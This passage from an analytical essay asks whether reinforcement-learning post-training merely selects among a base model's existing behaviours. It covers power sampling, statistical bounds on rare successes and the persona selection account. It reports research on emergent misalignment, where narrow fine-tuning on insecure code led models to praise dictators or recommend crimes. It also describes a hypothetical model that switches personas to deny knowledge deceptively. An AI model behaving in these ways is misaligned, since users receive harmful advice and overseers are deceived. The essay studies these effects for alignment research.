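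It is less clear what the student learned from about 60 solutions. The solutions did not include the test problems, so they must have helped through more general methods or habits. Cai and colleagues asked the teacher to explore several approaches, reflect on its work and check it for consistency. Perhaps the student could already reason this way but rarely did.

Very small hints can have this effect. Zhang and colleagues forced Qwen3-4B-Base to begin its responses with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. This raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2% and pass@16 from 30% to 35%. A useful control for the curriculum study would replace the teacher's solutions with an equal number of the student's own correct ones. If pass@256 rose as much, the teacher's information would not explain the gain.

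### Drawing from a sharpened base model

The most direct positive evidence for selection comes from an experiment that used no training or outside signal. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du draw responses from a base model's "power distribution", which is proportional to p₀(y | x)^α. This is the same reweighting as sharpening with the self-reward log p₀, with α = 1 + 1/β. Karan and Du report that a single response drawn this way is about as accurate as one from a model trained with a leading reinforcement-learning method, and sometimes more accurate.

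Power sampling sharpens the distribution over whole responses, while lowering the temperature sharpens each token's distribution separately. In the earlier example, the more common first token, A, led to ten equally likely continuations, while B usually led to a single one. Sharpening only the first token's distribution with α = 4 makes the model choose A 84% of the time. Sharpening the distribution over whole responses with the same α gives the usual response starting with B a probability of 99%. Power sampling can therefore favour a less likely first token if it leads to a very likely continuation.

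Calculating the power distribution exactly would require the probability of every possible response. Karan and Du instead use a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm, which repeatedly rewrites part of a response and accepts or rejects the change. In a simple version, the base model writes a new ending from a random point. The algorithm keeps the new ending if it makes the whole response more probable. If the new ending makes the response half as probable, the algorithm keeps it with probability (½)^(α−1), or one in eight when α = 4.

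This process involves many rewrites. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard algorithm as compute-intensive and slow to converge to the intended distribution. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a different algorithm that is 7 to 40 times faster and about as accurate.

If this accuracy holds generally, the base model's probabilities would contain enough information to find many of the solutions that people credit to reinforcement learning. But when Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling with α = 4 on other models, it helped much less.

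| Model and problems | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 71.10% | 71.80% | 73.45% | 84.37% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 75.98% | 74.60% | 78.53% | 89.26% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 46.15% | 46.80% | 49.65% | 59.27% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.00% | 16.67% | 9.58% | 23.13% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.58% | 13.33% | 13.75% | 22.92% |

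On MATH-500, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On the AIME problems, it gave no consistent improvement, and Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with it than with ordinary sampling.

The sampler itself may be partly responsible. On the AIME problems, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, with all responses limited to 8,192 tokens. An algorithm that followed the power distribution more closely might do better.

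These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that training only sharpens the base model's preferences, but they don't rule out the broader claim that training selects among responses the base model sometimes gives.

### What zero successes can establish

The limit of about 0.3% on the success rate after 1,000 failures is one case of a general formula. For a success rate p, setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5% gives

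p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, 256 failures mean that p is below about 1.2%, and 8,192 failures mean that it is below about 0.037%. Bringing the limit down to 10⁻¹⁰, the initial success rate in the example of staged amplification, would take about 30 billion failures.

The limit also applies only to the prompt and decoding settings used in the test. Yue et al. and Wu et al. both sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescales the results to sum to 1. Both also used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95.

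Suppose a solution needs a token that the base model gives a probability of 0.1, and one other token has the remaining 0.9. At a temperature of 0.6, the probabilities become 0.025 and 0.975. If the software applies the temperature before nucleus sampling, the more likely token now passes the 0.95 threshold by itself, and nucleus sampling discards the other. The base model would then fail on this problem no matter how many times it was sampled. In a choice between two tokens, these settings eliminate any token whose original probability is below about 0.15.

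Turning off the truncation would restore the missing solutions, but it would also produce more nonsense. Yue and colleagues found that the base model got worse at temperatures above 1, while the trained model changed little. A fair test would therefore choose the best settings for each model using problems not used in the test.

Small differences between models can also disappear when researchers repeat a test. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly tested the same base model on the same 120 problems, its pass@1 ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%.

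### Estimating rarer successes

Statisticians have ways to estimate probabilities that are too small for direct sampling, and some of them suit language models, because a model can compute the probability of any text it is given. One of these is importance sampling. Researchers would draw responses from the trained model π, which succeeds often, and then correct for how much rarer each success is under the base model:

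p = average over responses from π of R(y) × p₀(y | x)/π(y | x),

where R is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. If π succeeds 90% of the time and each success is 10¹⁰ times rarer under the base model, then p is 9 × 10⁻¹¹. A few hundred samples could establish this, whereas direct sampling would need tens of billions.

The ratio would vary between real responses. It is a product over hundreds or thousands of tokens, so a few responses can outweigh all the others. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the trained model's responses accounts for 99% of the base model's success rate. A sample of 1,000 would include none of these responses 90% of the time, and the estimate would then be about 100 times too low. The method can also miss solutions that the base model writes occasionally but the trained model has almost stopped writing.

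Large overestimates are much less likely. The estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so by Markov's inequality it can exceed 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ would support the claim that p is at least 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Direct sampling gives an upper limit on p when it finds no successes, and importance sampling could add a lower limit. Yue and colleagues computed the base model's probabilities for the trained model's responses, but reported them as perplexities.

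Another method, called splitting, estimates the probability of a long solution one step at a time. In the ten-step example, researchers could sample 1,000 continuations at each step and use a correct one as the start of the next. With about 100 successes at each step, multiplying the ten observed success rates would estimate a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ to within about 30%, using 10,000 samples in total. Researchers would need a way to recognize correct steps. If they can check steps only against one solution by the trained model, the estimate covers only that route.

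Such methods would also be useful because direct sampling takes a lot of compute. Wu and colleagues' mathematics test of ProRL's starting model used about 12.7 million responses, or more than 100 billion tokens at that model's usual response length.

Outsiders can't run any of these tests on closed models whose base versions are unreleased, because the tests require sampling from the base model thousands of times or reading its token probabilities. The largest models compared here have 32 billion parameters, and it is uncertain whether the same patterns hold for the strongest commercial models. Their developers could check, for example by measuring how often the base model solves each problem on a fixed list in 10,000 attempts, and could publish the results with the prompts and sampling settings.

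## Selection among personas and the limit it implies

Counting correct answers does not test the claim that post-training selects among personas. In *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues propose that a base model learns many hypotheses about the Assistant persona, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative.

On their account, each training example is evidence about that character. Training a model to give response y to prompt x adds weight to the hypotheses under which the Assistant would say y and takes weight from the others. Several hypotheses can keep some weight, so the user's message can still affect which version of the Assistant replies.

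Marks and colleagues describe a refinement that includes changing the Assistant's personality, beliefs, preferences and goals, and they set no limit on how much refinement can occur. They also discuss a stricter view, in which fine-tuning only conditions the base model on the training examples, much as Bayes' rule would. They find this view "somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence".

Part of that evidence comes from a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, completed an unfinished user message. In the message, the user tosses a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. Claude completed the message with the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Over 50 variations of the test, its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. Training had therefore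 changed how the model continued the user's words as well as the Assistant's.

*The persona selection model* also leaves open how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant explains. The possibilities range from a network that has its own goals and only plays the Assistant to one that simulates characters and has no goals. Anthropic's summary of the paper adds that longer and more intensive post-training may make future systems less like personas.

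### The limit for a fixed set of personas

The strict version of the claim has a simple mathematical form. Let p_k(y | x) be the probability that persona k gives response y to prompt x. The base model is then a mixture,

p₀(y | x) = Σ w_k p_k(y | x),

where the weights w_k are positive and add up to 1. *R²A* (2026) writes a similar formula for models that have received a description of a persona, with an integral in place of the sum. It calls the two factors persona selection and persona realization.

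Suppose that training can change only the weights, from w_k to v_k. Let S be any set of responses, such as all the correct solutions to a problem. The trained model q then satisfies

q(S | x) = Σ v_k p_k(S | x) ≤ max over k of p_k(S | x),

because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it. If the best persona solves the problem 30% of the time, changing the weights can never produce a model that solves it more often than that.

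Full support does not imply this limit, so this version of the selection claim can be false, provided the set of personas is fixed. If every possible response counts as a persona that always writes it, the best persona has a success rate of 1 and the limit rules out nothing.

Even with a fixed set of personas, training can make an extremely rare solution common. Suppose one persona has a weight of one in a billion and solves a problem 90% of the time, while no other persona ever solves it. The base model's success rate is 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, but training can raise it to 0.9. The KL divergence this requires is at most ln 10⁹, or 20.7 nats. The same change in weights would help with every other problem this persona can solve. Evidence from easy problems could therefore make a hard solution likely before the model has ever sampled it.

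The limit also holds if the weights depend on the prompt, although average performance can then be much better than with fixed weights. Suppose persona A solves 90% of algebra problems and 10% of geometry problems, and persona B does the reverse. On an equal mix of problems, any fixed weights give an average of 50%. A model that chooses the better persona for each problem reaches 90%.

Marks and colleagues give an example of such a choice. One persona, Alice, knows about events up to 2025, and another, Bob, knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate Alice in general and Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system would then be deceptive even though neither persona ever lies.

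### Switching and refining personas

Suppose a solution has two steps. Persona A gets step one right with probability 0.9 and step two with probability 0.01, while persona B has these probabilities reversed. Each persona completes the solution with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and so does every mixture of the two. A model that could use A for step one and B for step two would succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, 90 times as often.

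The mixture does not make this switch by itself. If A and B start with equal weights, a correct first step raises the probability that A is writing to 99%, so the mixture mostly continues as A and gets the second step right only about 2% of the time. To reach 0.81, training has to teach the model to switch to B just when the text looks most like A's work.

If the model can switch personas at any step without lowering the solution's probability, the limit on that probability is the product, over the steps, of the highest probability any persona gives each step. This limit exceeds the single-persona limit by a factor that can grow quickly with the number of steps. With ten steps that alternate between A's speciality and B's, one persona succeeds with probability 5.9 × 10⁻¹¹. One switch raises the limit to 5.3 × 10⁻⁹, and nine switches raise it to 0.35.

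If a model can switch personas without limit, the claim again rules out almost nothing. With ten personas that each write a different digit with probability 0.99, a model could write any chosen 40-digit serial number 67% of the time by switching to the right persona before each digit. The sequence of switches would contain all 133 bits of information needed to specify the number. A claim that allows switching therefore needs a limit on how many switches training can teach, or on the information training can use to choose them.

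Refinement weakens the limit differently, by changing the personas themselves. The table shows the highest success rate in the two-step example if training can also multiply each correct step's probability by a limited factor, up to a maximum probability of 1.

| What training may change | Highest probability of getting both steps right |
|---|---|
| Only the weights | 0.009 |
| The weights, and each step by a factor of up to 2 | 0.02 |
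| The weights, and each step by a factor of up to 10 | 0.1 |
| The weights, and each step by a factor of up to 100 | 1 |
| The persona, once, between the steps | 0.81 |

Raising persona A's success rate from 0.009 to 0.81 by refinement requires a KL divergence of only about 3.3 nats from its original behaviour on this problem, so a modest amount of refinement can do as much as switching personas. Marks and colleagues allow refinement without saying how much, so a model that outperformed the best original persona would refute the strict mixture account but not theirs.

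### Narrow training and unrelated traits

Their account makes more definite predictions about character. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of person would give that response. If people who respond that way also tend to behave in some other way, training a model on the response should make it more likely to show the other behavior too.

Their main example is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not requested. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of such responses depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight selected questions and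 6% on 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

A small calculation shows how selection among personas could cause this. Suppose a careful assistant writes flawed code 5% of the time and a malicious one 90% of the time, and the malicious one starts with a weight of 0.1%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 18, so three of them raise the malicious persona's weight to 85%. But if the user asks for flawed code and both personas comply 90% of the time, the weights stay the same because both are equally likely to write it.

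Real training is not this kind of exact updating with just two personas. Such updating would give the malicious persona practically all the weight after 6,000 examples, yet most of the trained models' answers were still harmless. Training may favour a persona that is only occasionally malicious, or it may change the model's weights much less than Bayes' rule would require.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists replications with other training data, such as bad medical advice, and with several types of model. But according to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Turner and colleagues found that within the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code had this effect only in versions specialized in coding.

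Marks and colleagues also describe a harmless case. A model that learned to use archaic bird names could answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by saying the United States has 38 states. This is hard to explain as damage to safety training, and it fits the idea that the model had learned something about who was speaking.

### What happens when the user asks for bad code

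Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, as the calculation predicts.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general method. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removed it for testing. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1, this almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three kinds of training data, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, an instruction that described subtle errors in the code also worked, but a very similar instruction that did not mention errors had no such effect.

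Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training response less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour in general. This explanation does not require a malicious character. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. The choice of language has little to do with morals, so the general mechanism may be broader than selection among characters.

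The effect also does not disappear completely when users in the training data ask for the insecure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, retested GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code that users had requested for education. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate rose to 7.1%, averaged over seven training runs, when they wrapped the same questions in text about preparing material for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, reached only 0.3% with the educational wording.

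Mixing in harmless data had a similar result. Models trained on data with 20% insecure code were instructed to format their answers as Python strings, and GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time. Without that instruction, the rates were below 0.4% and 2.1%, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code.

Dubiński and colleagues interpret this as the model learning "conditional personas". A mixture can represent these if its weights depend on the prompt. But in the simple calculation, requested code was no evidence of malice in any context, so the 7.1% counts against that calculation. The persona account can accommodate the result, but predicting it would require specifying in advance which prompts bring out the malicious persona.

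### Rival explanations

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect depends mainly on how similar a prompt is to the training data. The researchers measured this similarity using the model's internal activity before the harmful training, on 822 prompts from real conversations. Across 12 combinations of model and data, prompts further from the training data tended to produce less evil answers after the training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 before it.

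They then changed the format of the training data but kept its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. When they instead prompted a model to play an evil persona, its answers showed no relationship with distance. These findings count against a complete switch to one evil character but are compatible with weights that depend on the prompt. For three of the four datasets, prompts closer to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which may explain part of the correlation there but does not explain the result for insecure code.

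*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) defends another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. On this view, harmful training should make models less safe, but there is no particular reason to expect narrow training on good answers to make them safer elsewhere. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports such an improvement in a model that had been trained only to be helpful. Fine-tuning it on well-behaved answers that left out certain categories of danger made it safer in those categories too.

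Nadaf tries to distinguish an inference account, in which training changes the model's estimate of who is speaking, from one in which broad changes are a by-product of optimization. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same responses after a description of either a reckless or a careful speaker, and identified the pattern of internal activity that differed between the two. Removing this pattern throughout a harmful fine-tuning run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. When he added the pattern to the original model, it gave misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

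Spreading a fixed amount of bad training data over four subjects also increased broad misalignment. The inference account predicts this, because bad behaviour in several subjects is better evidence of bad character than bad behaviour in one.

Other results from the same study are less favourable. Removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment did not isolate the broad trait. Training on insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational version produced them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the opposite of what the persona account predicts. The model had also been through post-training, so the pattern may not have come from pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some evidence on this point. Patterns extracted from early in the pre-training of OLMo-3, an openly documented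 model, could still change the traits of the final post-trained version.

### Whether the personas stay the same

The strict mixture also requires training to leave the individual personas unchanged. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested this by asking models to play 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and to answer 30 questions about moral attitudes ten times each on a scale from 0 to 5. Training GPT-4o on insecure code raised the share of 0s and 5s from 19% to 73%. Training it on secure code instead raised the share to 48%.

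Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent. Across four model families, Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, so much of the change came from fine-tuning in general. They conclude that harmful training damages the model's ability to represent different characters and may also change which one it selects.

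This is evidence against a strict mixture if the same role-playing instruction picks out the same persona before and after training. A defender of the mixture account could reply that, after training, the instruction selects a blend of the tour guide and a persona with more extreme opinions. Ruling that out would require an independent way to identify the personas.

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that training also changes how strongly a persona description affects a model's answers. Depending on the model, the average effect after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size in the base model. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of personal attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. The effects generally kept their direction. This pattern resembles an uneven refinement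 of existing personas more than a simple change in the weights given to them.

### Character and capability

None of these experiments tests whether training can make a model outperform the best persona on a difficult problem. Training on code surprisingly makes the Assistant praise dictators, but a base model can already write such lines for a villain, so the trained model has not gone beyond what some persona would readily say.

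A model's character can also change while its knowledge stays about the same. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two models either on openly malicious answers or on incorrect advice. The malicious answers caused far more misalignment but hardly changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The incorrect advice lowered those scores and caused almost no misalignment. Costa and Vicente detected no loss on a sample of 228 MMLU questions after training on insecure code.

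If character can change without a change in capability, evidence that training selects a character does not show that it also selects capabilities. Marks and colleagues cite evidence for and against the selection of capabilities. Language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in pre-training text, which suggests that post-training adds little. But small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

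The learned combinations of string functions may be counterexamples to the strict limit, but nobody has measured how well the best persona in the starting model could perform them. Trying many role-playing prompts would not settle this. If each prompt produces a mixture of personas, its success rate cannot exceed that of the best persona, which may perform better than any prompt tested.

Researchers could avoid this difficulty by creating the personas themselves. They could train a small model from scratch on text by two artificial authors with the abilities of A and B, with each document written by only one of them, and then reward the model for completing both steps. If training changes only the weights on the two authors, the success rate should never rise above 0.009. A rate near 0.81 would suggest that the model had learned to switch between authors. A higher rate would require the model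 to have improved on the abilities of at least one author.
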